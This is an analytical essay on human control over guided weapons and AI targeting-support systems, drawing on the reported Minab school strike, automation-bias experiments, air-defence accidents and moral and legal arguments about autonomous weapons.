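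The laser made Brimstone useful in Afghanistan, where it would otherwise have stayed on the ground, so human control doesn't always reduce military effectiveness. But British aircraft could circle there without much danger from air defences. A crew attacking a tank column protected by modern anti-aircraft missiles might not survive long enough to keep a laser on the target, so it would have a strong reason to choose the radar mode.

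### A ship that can move

At sea there may be fewer civilian objects, but the target can travel a long way before the missile arrives. A missile flying 500 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour takes about 33 minutes. In that time, a warship moving at 30 knots, or about 56 kilometres an hour, can cover about 31 kilometres. If its direction is unknown, it could be anywhere in a circle with that radius. The circle's area is π(*vt*)², where *v* is the ship's speed and *t* is the missile's flight time. In this example, that is about 3,000 square kilometres.

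If someone sends the missile the ship's new position five minutes before impact, the ship can move only about 4.6 kilometres in the remaining time, and the area it could be in shrinks to about 67 square kilometres. Because the area is proportional to the square of the time, cutting the age of the information to 15 per cent of its earlier value cuts the area to just over 2 per cent.

If there is one other ship for every 200 square kilometres of sea, the large circle contains about 15 other ships. The small circle would contain another ship in about one of every three attacks. In both cases the crew has decided to attack the same warship, but without the update the seeker has to find it among many more ships.

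An update can therefore preserve the crew's choice of target even if nobody sees the ship again or can stop the missile. This works only if someone has kept track of the right ship, because a precise new position for the wrong one would make matters worse. Delays before launch also widen the circle in which the ship could be. If the first report is already 15 minutes old when the crew fires, the circle grows to about 6,300 square kilometres. Planners can often narrow the area, because ships rarely sail at full speed in a random direction.

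### LRASM and the "specific target group"

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which American bombers have carried since 2018, is designed for this problem. Its users give it a target and the target's likely location. On the way, it can receive updates over a data link, detect ships' radars and change course to avoid defences. Close to the target, an infrared camera helps it identify the ship and choose the aimpoint. If the link fails, the missile can continue by itself.

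The US government treats LRASM as semi-autonomous because people select the ship or group of ships to target. This classification exempts it from the additional senior review that many autonomous weapons need.

At the extremes, LRASM is clearly semi-autonomous if a crew sends it after a particular destroyer the crew has been tracking, and would clearly be autonomous if sent to a stretch of sea to attack any destroyer of a certain class.

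An attack on a formation of six warships is harder to classify if the crew lets the missile pick which ship to hit. US policy allows this because the formation is a discrete group. CNAS gives an older example from land warfare, the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of armoured vehicles. Each warhead can select its own vehicle. At best, one bomb covers an area of about 450 by 150 metres. The warheads act almost at once over this small area, so the vehicles they find are very likely to be the ones people chose. But six warships can scatter over thousands of square kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight, and other ships can arrive.

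The anti-ship Tomahawk makes the distinction seem even less clear. Its crew also fired at a particular ship, yet CNAS classes it as autonomous because it searched for its target. LRASM may search too. If it belongs in a different category, that must be because its sensors and updates make it much more likely to find the ship its crew selected. The classification then depends partly on how well the missile performs, which outsiders can't check.

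In a 2013 test off California, an LRASM followed a planned route for the first half of its flight and then guided itself, reportedly hitting one of three ships in the area. Outside observers could not tell whether the missile had selected that ship itself or had identified a ship that people had selected for it, though some took the test as proof that it chose its own target.

"Specific target group" is a workable rule for what people must do before launch, because investigators can ask a crew which ships it selected and how it knew where they were. It is a poor description of what happens when the missile arrives. A more revealing question is what the missile does if none of the selected ships is there. If it crashes into the sea, the crew's choice still governs the attack, but if it attacks the next best match, the weapon has selected a new target. How LRASM behaves in that situation isn't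 public.

### The school in Minab

A better seeker does not correct people's choice of the wrong target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Iranian officials have claimed up to 180 deaths, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cautioned that there had been no final accounting.

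There is strong evidence that American Tomahawks hit the school. Officials involved in the inquiry said that two struck the building and its grounds. Several analysts said that the missile in a video of the attack released by Iranian state media did not resemble any Iranian missile, according to WXXI News' *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The United States was the only country in the conflict that used Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and his government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

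The missiles seem to have hit where they were aimed. A UN fact-finding mission of independent experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, Gulf News reported. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* relayed early findings, obtained by the New York Times, that officers at US Central Command had generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

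**The target data.** The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that by 2018 it had painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website and was named on online maps, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). By 2019 an American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. As in Belgrade, someone inside the organisation had information that could have prevented the attack, but it never reached the people who needed it.

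Some of the accounts are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019, when commercial images already showed the pitch. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Planners would have needed to check different things for an attack on a person believed to be present than for an attack on a listed military building. Both accounts could be partly true, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they are.

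Nobody has publicly established who approved the strike or what information that person had. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though staff had prepared targets before the war began. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for such a large opening attack left less time to finalise targets.

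The command's civilian harm team, whose job was to look for civilians, had also shrunk from ten members to one after cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. No member of such a team reviewed the school. These reviews weren't mandatory, but they had become routine. It is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake. A reviewer using the same database might have missed it, but one who checked an ordinary online map could have found the school in a few minutes.

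**Artificial intelligence.** Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for planners and commanders. Staff entered the site along with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, although it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company later added a check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

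The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, and NDTV's headline claims more than the evidence supports. The Pentagon told Bloomberg, in a statement NDTV also carried, that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may be accurate, but it doesn't settle the main question of how closely the people who approved the recommendation examined it. The public doesn't know how Maven ranked the site, whether it displayed the age of the data or whether anyone questioned the result.

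Two strikes hit the school about 40 minutes apart, according to a Fox News photo caption. If the interval is right, controllers might have had time to divert the second missile after launch, but only if it had a working data link and they knew what the first had hit. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, which was probably too late to divert the missile. No published account establishes when the second missile was launched or whether anyone tried to stop it.

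The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The US government rejected the report, and its findings are not legally binding. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the American inquiry. Officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained that the inquiry was continuing. In late November the Pentagon had still given no public reason for the strike, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*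 (2026) on the Russian news site 72news.ru.

### The four questions

"Release" means launch for every weapon except Harop, for which it means ordering the dive. The times and areas are rough because they depend on the distance and on settings that users rarely publish.

| Weapon | Who selects the target? | Who decides on release? | What can people change or stop afterwards? | For how long, over what area and against what does it then act without a human? |
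|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk against land targets | Planners and commanders | The commander who orders the launch; the crew carries it out | The destination, if it has a working data link | Up to about two hours, along a planned route, against whatever stands at the aimpoint |
| One-way drone with preset coordinates | Whoever supplies the coordinates | The launch team, under orders | Nothing, in the basic version | Often several hours, along a preset route, against whatever stands at the coordinates |
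| Storm Shadow | Planners and commanders | The aircrew, under orders | Nothing, in the standard version | About a quarter of an hour over 250 kilometres, against whatever matches the stored image |
| Brimstone, laser mode | The crew or soldiers who mark the vehicle | The aircrew | The aimpoint, until the last few seconds | Usually under a minute, over a few kilometres, against whatever the laser marks |
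| Brimstone, radar mode | The crew chooses a group or area; the seeker picks the vehicle | The aircrew | Nothing | Usually under a minute, in an area set before launch, against vehicles that fit the profile |
| LRASM | People choose a ship or group; the seeker identifies it | The aircrew, under orders | The target's position and perhaps the target, while the link holds | Up to half an hour or more, over tens to thousands of square kilometres, against ships that match |
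| Anti-ship Tomahawk (retired) | People chose a ship; the radar determined which one the missile attacked | The ship's crew, under orders | Nothing | Half an hour or more, over all the sea the ship could have reached, against ships its radar accepted |
| Harpy | The weapon, from radar signals | The launch team, under orders | Nothing | Hours, over an area set before launch, against any radar that matches its library |
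| Harop, with an operator | The operator | The operator | The whole attack, until the last few seconds, if the link holds | Normally not at all; if the link fails, this depends on its settings |

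## How people judge targets under time pressure and with machine advice

Someone approves a missile's use before it flies, even if it then spends hours searching by itself. The record of an approval looks much the same whether the officer studied the evidence for an hour or glanced at a screen, so it is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgment.

A better test is to compare how often a reviewer approves sound targets with how often they approve mistaken ones. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of both rejects one proposal in 20, but those rejections have nothing to do with whether the target is sound. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of the sound targets and 30 per cent of the mistaken ones is clearly judging them. Frequent rejections prove little by themselves, because someone could reject a third of all proposals at random.

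Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. If staff did expect Maven to flag outdated information before the strike on the school in Minab, they made an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgment.

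Automation bias can be strong even when people can check the automated advice. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants monitored simple gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 acted on incorrect automated instructions that other information contradicted.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

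In the early 2000s, the US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk missile with a data link, which created a new job for a controller who would watch the missiles in flight and redirect one to a new target, such as an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar. The Navy expected that a single strike might involve 128 missiles. Cummings, who was helping to design the controller's display, wanted to know how much advice the computer should give.

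*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, reports an experiment in which 64 undergraduates trained for about an hour and a half and then worked from a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile for a newly discovered target twice, once with the computer's ranking of the candidates and once without it. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because its algorithm could not take into account intelligence that they had.

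The students decided significantly faster with the ranking. It did not significantly change their overall accuracy, but they made more errors when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 40 (p = 0.024). Students with a wrong ranking took no longer to decide, which suggests that many of them did not stop to consider the contradiction.

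One weakness of the experiment is that students who got a wrong ranking also had extra information to deal with, so their problem may simply have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain accepted that the test did not establish cause and effect, but they still made their next design cautious. The computer listed every missile that could be sent to the new target and how long the controller had to decide, but it did not recommend a missile.

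In a realistic simulation on two screens, 42 Navy personnel controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. Published analyses disagree on whether the missile operators also lost track of the overall situation.

The results suggested that performance starts to fall significantly once an operator is busy about 70 per cent of the time. Urgent tasks arrive at uneven intervals, so some have to wait even though the operator is free nearly a third of the time. In the simplest model of a queue, a new task waits on average *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times as long as a typical task takes, where *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy. The wait is one task length when the operator is busy 50 per cent of the time, 2.3 at 70 per cent and nine at 90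 per cent. A missile keeps flying during the wait, so the chance to redirect it may pass.

The operators also had to answer questions in a chat window, such as how many missiles would hit by a certain time. Their instructors told them repeatedly that chat was the least important task, but *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reported that many answered every message before they dealt with an urgent target. Operators who were still answering messages ten seconds after an urgent request tended to score worse overall. The correlation was −0.29, which accounts for only about 8 or 9 per cent of the variation in scores, and Cummings called the analysis exploratory.

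Participants in these experiments only chose which missile to send. They did not have to judge whether a target was lawful or correctly identified, and no lives depended on their choices. The Navy experiment does show why a data link can give an operator only nominal control. The operator of 16 missiles could redirect any one of them but could not give all of them proper attention.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

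Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on advice among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

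In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the instructions described as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, their reliance on it rose and then fell as their AI background score increased. This score combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance that participants would change their answer was 20 per cent at the lowest score, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

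The pattern is plausible, but it is based on how often people changed their answers, and that includes changing a wrong answer to a right one, which is good judgment. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is little data at the top of that scale. Participants who got every practice round wrong followed the algorithm more readily than those who got every round right, which is sensible for someone who cannot do the task.

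*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets took the same test in May 2025. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

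Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets changed their answers to follow the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, so there should have been roughly 520 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the algorithm's advice was the same. A cadet who then changed nothing would count as having rejected correct advice.

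The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It is a good sign that the cadets took testing into account. But they had only the description to go on, and the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. An officer told that a targeting program has passed its tests is in much the same position.

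Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but they did not assign anyone to receive it, so they can't show this. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public, when guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets may have differed in other ways, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

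Other features of the design limit what it can show about combat:

- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Targeting software often works the other way round and shows people a proposal first, which gives them less reason to form an independent view.
- The advice was wrong about half the time. In practice, a reviewer may see hundreds of good proposals before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate.
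- The test could detect only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had missed.
- Nobody was tired, frightened or responsible for a death. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that injuries, psychological stress and relationships within a unit can lead people in war to decide differently on the same information.

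The experiment is therefore better evidence that training and the way a system is described can affect officers' decisions than of how often they would approve a wrong target. The error rate in the survey was 8 per cent, but the rate in an operations centre could be much higher or lower.

### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

The best-documented cases of people deciding quickly with a machine's help come from air defence. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew believed a hostile aircraft was descending towards them, but the airliner was climbing.

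Researchers disagree about what went wrong. Kahn and colleagues see the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Cummings blames the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so crew members had to work out the trend by comparing successive readings during the fight.

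Cummings's explanation is more convincing on altitude. The system held the right data, but people who have to calculate an answer under fire can get it wrong without distrusting the machine. Good interface design matters even for experts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reaches a similar conclusion about airline pilots, whose training does not fully protect them from the automation bias that a poor interface encourages.

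During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Patriot's automated system had failed to recognise the aircraft as friendly. According to Cummings, operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they lacked training for such a complex system. Horowitz and Kahn add that established practice favoured the automatic settings, which made operators less likely to correct the computer's initial error.

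The veto made the short deadline more dangerous, because a confused crew that did nothing let the attack go ahead. Under a rule like positive control of nuclear bombers, doing nothing would have stopped the attack.

There is a good reason to accept this risk in air defence, because a battery that waits for certainty may fire too late to save the people it is protecting. A ballistic missile travelling at 1,500 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in ten seconds. In Technology and Society, Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. Several such delays can use up the time available against rockets or missiles.

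Planned strikes rarely involve the urgency that can excuse a rushed judgement in air defence. A fuel depot will usually still be there tomorrow, and delay is unlikely to put the attackers' lives at risk. The deadline often comes from the commander's timetable or the number of targets on the list, and a commander can change either. Time pressure is more like that of air defence when a target appears during a mission and seems to threaten an imminent attack, as the car in Kabul did.

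The display problem also applies, more directly, to planned strikes. The staff who approved the Minab strike may have had the correct information about the school in their systems, much as the Vincennes had the right altitudes. A reviewer needs to see that the intelligence is seven years old, or that two databases disagree, without having to search. A target list can also have an equivalent of the Patriot's default settings if proposed targets stay on it unless someone objects, because an overworked reviewer then approves a target by doing nothing.

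### From finding targets to reviewing them

Decision-support systems propose, rank or check targets for people to approve. Without such a system, an analyst building a case for attacking a depot has to read the reports, compare the images and decide what is missing, and so usually learns which parts of the case are weak. A reviewer who receives a finished proposal from the software sees the conclusion and perhaps a summary of the evidence, but may never learn which facts were left out or which other explanations fit the evidence.

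A conscientious reviewer can still miss the main problem. For example, software might label a building as a command post because several known fighters' phones have been there. The reviewer confirms that the phone records, the coordinates and the date are correct. But the fighters may have gone there because the building is a clinic. To find this out, the reviewer has to ask why else they might have visited, and nothing in the proposal prompts that question.

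Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which about 20 people using Maven, the software that recommended the Minab site, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This is impressive evidence of efficiency, but it does not show whether the 20 people examined each target as carefully as the larger staff had.

The claim of over-reliance on Maven before the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the press. The Pentagon's official position, in a statement carried by NDTV, is that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The revised US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, includes a warning against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

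Accounts of Israel's systems in Gaza conflict more sharply. The most serious claims come from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, which the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published in April 2024. The officers said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the person was male.

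The Israeli military denied this. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. This is their interpretation of a newspaper's reporting, and it doesn't exclude short reviews, because commanders could have accepted weak evidence and also given reviewers little time.

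In November 2023, the Israeli military described on its website a system called the Gospel, which produced recommendations for a human analyst. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A match would be reassuring if analysts reached their conclusions separately, but analysts who saw the recommendation first might simply have agreed with it. No public record appears to show whether analysts saw the recommendation first or how long their reviews took.

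The officers' figures, if accurate, also suggest that there may have been time for longer reviews. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,170 hours, which 26 people could finish in a month. An army that could mount such a campaign could probably have found 26 reviewers, though ten minutes might still be too little to judge whether someone is a fighter.

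### One minute for each proposal

The same arithmetic applies to any system that produces proposals faster than people can examine them. If software proposes 300 targets an hour and five people review them, each reviewer has one minute per target, with no spare time for breaks, telephone calls or difficult cases.

Performance in the missile simulation fell when people were busy 70 per cent of the time. If the reviewers are to be no busier than that, they have only 42 seconds for each proposal. If a proper check takes four minutes, the work requires 20 people who never pause, or about 29 who are busy 70 per cent of the time. Five reviewers working without a break could properly check only 75 proposals an hour, so the software would have to slow down to that rate.

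A fixed average also hides how much the time needed varies between targets. A reviewer may need ten seconds to confirm that a known missile launcher is still in the same empty field, and an hour to find out who lives in a house. If the reviewer has to handle 60 proposals an hour, every extra minute spent on the house leaves less time for other targets, unless the commander allows the reviewer to set the difficult case aside.

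Reviewers may also come under pressure to stop rejecting proposals. Suppose 285 of the 300 proposals are sound and 15 are mistaken. A good team catches ten of the mistakes but wrongly rejects a tenth of the sound targets, about 28, so only ten of its roughly 38 rejections are correct. A commander who looks only at the rejections may conclude that the reviewers are getting in the way, although they have stopped two-thirds of the mistaken attacks. If the reviewers respond by approving everything, 15 mistaken attacks an hour go ahead instead of five.

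This calculation assumes that someone eventually learns which rejections were right. Nobody may, because analysts rarely go back to study a target that the force never attacked. A commander could test reviewers by mixing in proposals that the testers know to be false, much as airport software tests security staff by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. The results would show whether reviewers treat mistaken proposals differently from sound ones, though the tests would have to stay separate from live attacks.

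### When machine advice improves judgment

People also make serious mistakes without machine advice, and software can catch some of them. In a study of airline icing that Cummings and Guerlain cite, pilots with an automated adviser responded better than unaided pilots when the advice was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Whether such a tool helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right and how easily people can recognise its mistakes.

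Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence that people can learn to use advice well. Among participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds, those with the least background in AI used the algorithm's advice successfully about 50 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. These figures count only answers that people changed, from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The result still suggests that knowledge of AI can help people tell good advice from bad, not just make them more or less willing to follow it.

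Software is easiest to justify when it checks a human decision against other information. In the report that NDTV carried, targeting experts hoped that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Computers are also well suited to comparing thousands of addresses with a list of hospitals, a task in which tired people are likely to make mistakes.

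Such a check could help even if it made people less careful. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 30 per cent of mistaken targets, and an automated check misses 20 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, 6 per cent of mistakes get past both. If the reviewer becomes less careful and misses 80 per cent, 16 per cent get past both, which is still less than the 30 per cent the reviewer missed alone. The benefit shrinks or disappears if both rely on the same outdated database.

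Software can also save time that people could spend on harder questions, if their commander chooses to use it that way. If staff can prepare a target in a tenth of the time, they could examine the same number of targets more thoroughly, or approve ten times as many with no more thought about each. The published claims for Maven mostly concern speed and staff numbers, so they don't show which option commanders have chosen.

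Requiring people to explain their decisions may help as well. Cummings (2006) describes flight-simulation experiments in which participants who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of omission and commission, and did better overall. She also warns that people tend to feel less responsible in groups, and suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. That advice is hard to reconcile with the need for more reviewers. One way to do both is to divide the targets among a larger staff and have one named person examine each target and explain in writing why the evidence is good enough.

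## Whether a human must decide: the moral and legal arguments

If people approve wrong targets when they are rushed or trust a machine too much, the demand for a human decision needs justifying. Cummings thinks human involvement is worth having only where it improves results. Others want a person to decide even if a machine would do better, or doubt that a machine could ever do the job. Their four main arguments concern legal judgement, blame, dignity and the freedom to hold fire. These arguments are independent and apply to different weapons.

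### Judging what is excessive

The legal argument has three premises:

1. Attackers must judge whether the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
2. This means weighing things that have no common unit, in circumstances nobody can fully list beforehand, and only a person can do it.
3. When a weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, no person makes the judgement.

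If all three are true, the attack is unlawful even if it turns out well. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, made a broader version of this argument in 2012. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky quote his conclusion that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, disputes the claim that only a person can do this. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, because a robot feels no fear or anger and can risk its own destruction to confirm a target. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against coded rules and block any that broke them. Soldiers don't set a very high standard for robots to meet. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, cites research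 suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed someone innocent.

Arkin's case is stronger for infantry than for long-range strikes. The people who approve an attack on a fuel depot usually sit in an operations centre, where they have less reason to fear for their lives. The mistakes in Belgrade and Minab seem to have come from bad data rather than rage, and a robot using the same databases would probably have attacked the same buildings.

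It is also hard to test whether a machine judges proportionality well. Testers can score how often software mistakes a bus for a tank because there is a right answer, but there is no such answer for whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Suppose three experienced commanders review 100 invented attacks and agree on 60 of them. Testers can check a program against those 60, but on the other 40 at least one commander will think the program is wrong whatever it answers. Judgement matters most in those 40 cases, and human commanders do no better on them by this measure. The argument for preferring a person therefore has to rest on a person's ability to give reasons and answer for the decision, and not on accuracy alone.

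The weakest premise is that nobody makes the judgement. Heather Roff, who helped Article 36 develop the idea of meaningful human control, argues in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that control consists of rules and processes. She notes that legal duties fall on people, not weapons, and that commanders can delegate tasks. A commander can therefore judge proportionality before launch. Shany and Shereshevsky also struggle to identify any rule of humanitarian law that expressly requires human control over the weapon.

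The legal argument establishes that someone must judge whether a strike is lawful and have good reason to think that judgement will still hold at impact. This limits how long and how widely a weapon may search, but it doesn't always require a person to make the final choice of target.

### Finding someone to blame

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made the best-known argument about responsibility in 2007, in an article that is also called *Killer Robots*. It runs roughly as follows:

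1. It is wrong to fight a war in a way that leaves nobody who can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. The candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmer can't predict what a learning machine will do, and may have warned its users about that. The officer sent the machine but did not choose its target. Punishing the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer.

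Lawyers make a similar point: most serious crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine does not have. *Warfare* explains that critics therefore fear criminal law would lose its power to encourage responsible use.

The usual reply is that a person still decided to use the weapon, and is a better candidate for blame than the weapon is. If an officer switches on a sentry gun that fires at anything that moves, beside a path that children take to school, and it shoots a child, the officer was reckless. This is true even though the gun "selected" the child, and even if nobody predicted which child would walk past. The reply seems to deal with the worst cases, because a commander can be reckless to use a weapon at all if it is too unpredictable to use safely.

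An autonomous weapon can sometimes kill civilians without anyone being to blame. Suppose tests have shown that such a weapon hits the wrong target in one attack out of 100, while human crews do so in two. A commander who chooses the weapon has acted well. When it eventually kills a family by mistake, it would be unfair to blame the commander, and possibly nobody else did anything wrong either.

But there can also be no one to blame for a wrongful death when a human decides to strike. A person made the decision in the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians, and the official review found no negligence. If armies could fight only when some individual would be to blame for every wrongful death, they could not use crewed aircraft either. Sparrow's opening premise is therefore too strong if it applies to each death separately.

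A weaker version of the accountability argument is easier to defend. It holds that armed forces should not arrange their attacks so that nobody can be held responsible for them, because people then have less reason to take care. An officer who expects investigators to blame the software may not check what else is in the search area. Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious harm even if no individual had committed a crime. That would give governments a reason to be careful and victims some compensation, although it would not hold any individual responsible.

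The responsibility argument therefore applies most strongly to weapons whose behaviour people can't predict, such as those that keep learning in the field, and only weakly to a missile that flies to the coordinates an officer gave it.

### Being killed by a sensor match

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. On this view, respect for human life requires anyone who decides to kill to recognise the target as a person and weigh what the death would mean. A machine can't do either, because it only detects that sensor data fit a pattern. The target therefore dies as an object, even if a human would also have killed them as an enemy soldier. Heyns added that the target has no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

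People under artillery fire can't appeal to anyone either, because the gunners may be 20 kilometres away, firing at a square on a map. Someone who lays a mine may be asleep at home when it explodes. Roff points out that nobody has physical control over any weapon after its release, from a slingstone to a nuclear missile. She thinks it could be inhumane to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon just because a person fired the mortar. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that if programmers have built a weapon to attack only lawful targets, it isn't obvious how their decision differs morally from a soldier's.

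The best reply draws on Article 36's distinction between weapons aimed at a place and time and weapons that strike whatever fits a profile. Whoever gave the gunners the map square judged that enemy soldiers were there at that time. When a drone searches for anyone whose shape and movements fit a profile, no person has judged the individual it finds, or even decided where and when to attack. The same objection applies to mines. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but mainly because they maim civilians long after a war, so the ban is weak evidence that states accept the argument about dignity.

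The distinction is real, but it is less clear why the person killed should care about it. A soldier who had to choose between a 4 per cent risk of death from shells and a 2 per cent risk from autonomous drones would probably choose the drones. Heyns's supporters can answer that an indignity is still an indignity even if people rationally accept it to stay alive. That is a fair point, but it makes dignity a consideration to weigh against lives rather than an absolute bar.

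### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky try to explain what a machine's decision lacks without relying on accuracy, blame or compassion. They start from the premise that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them. A soldier can decline to shoot out of pity or principle, or for no reason the soldier could explain. An autonomous weapon can't decline in this way because it attacks whatever fits its instructions.

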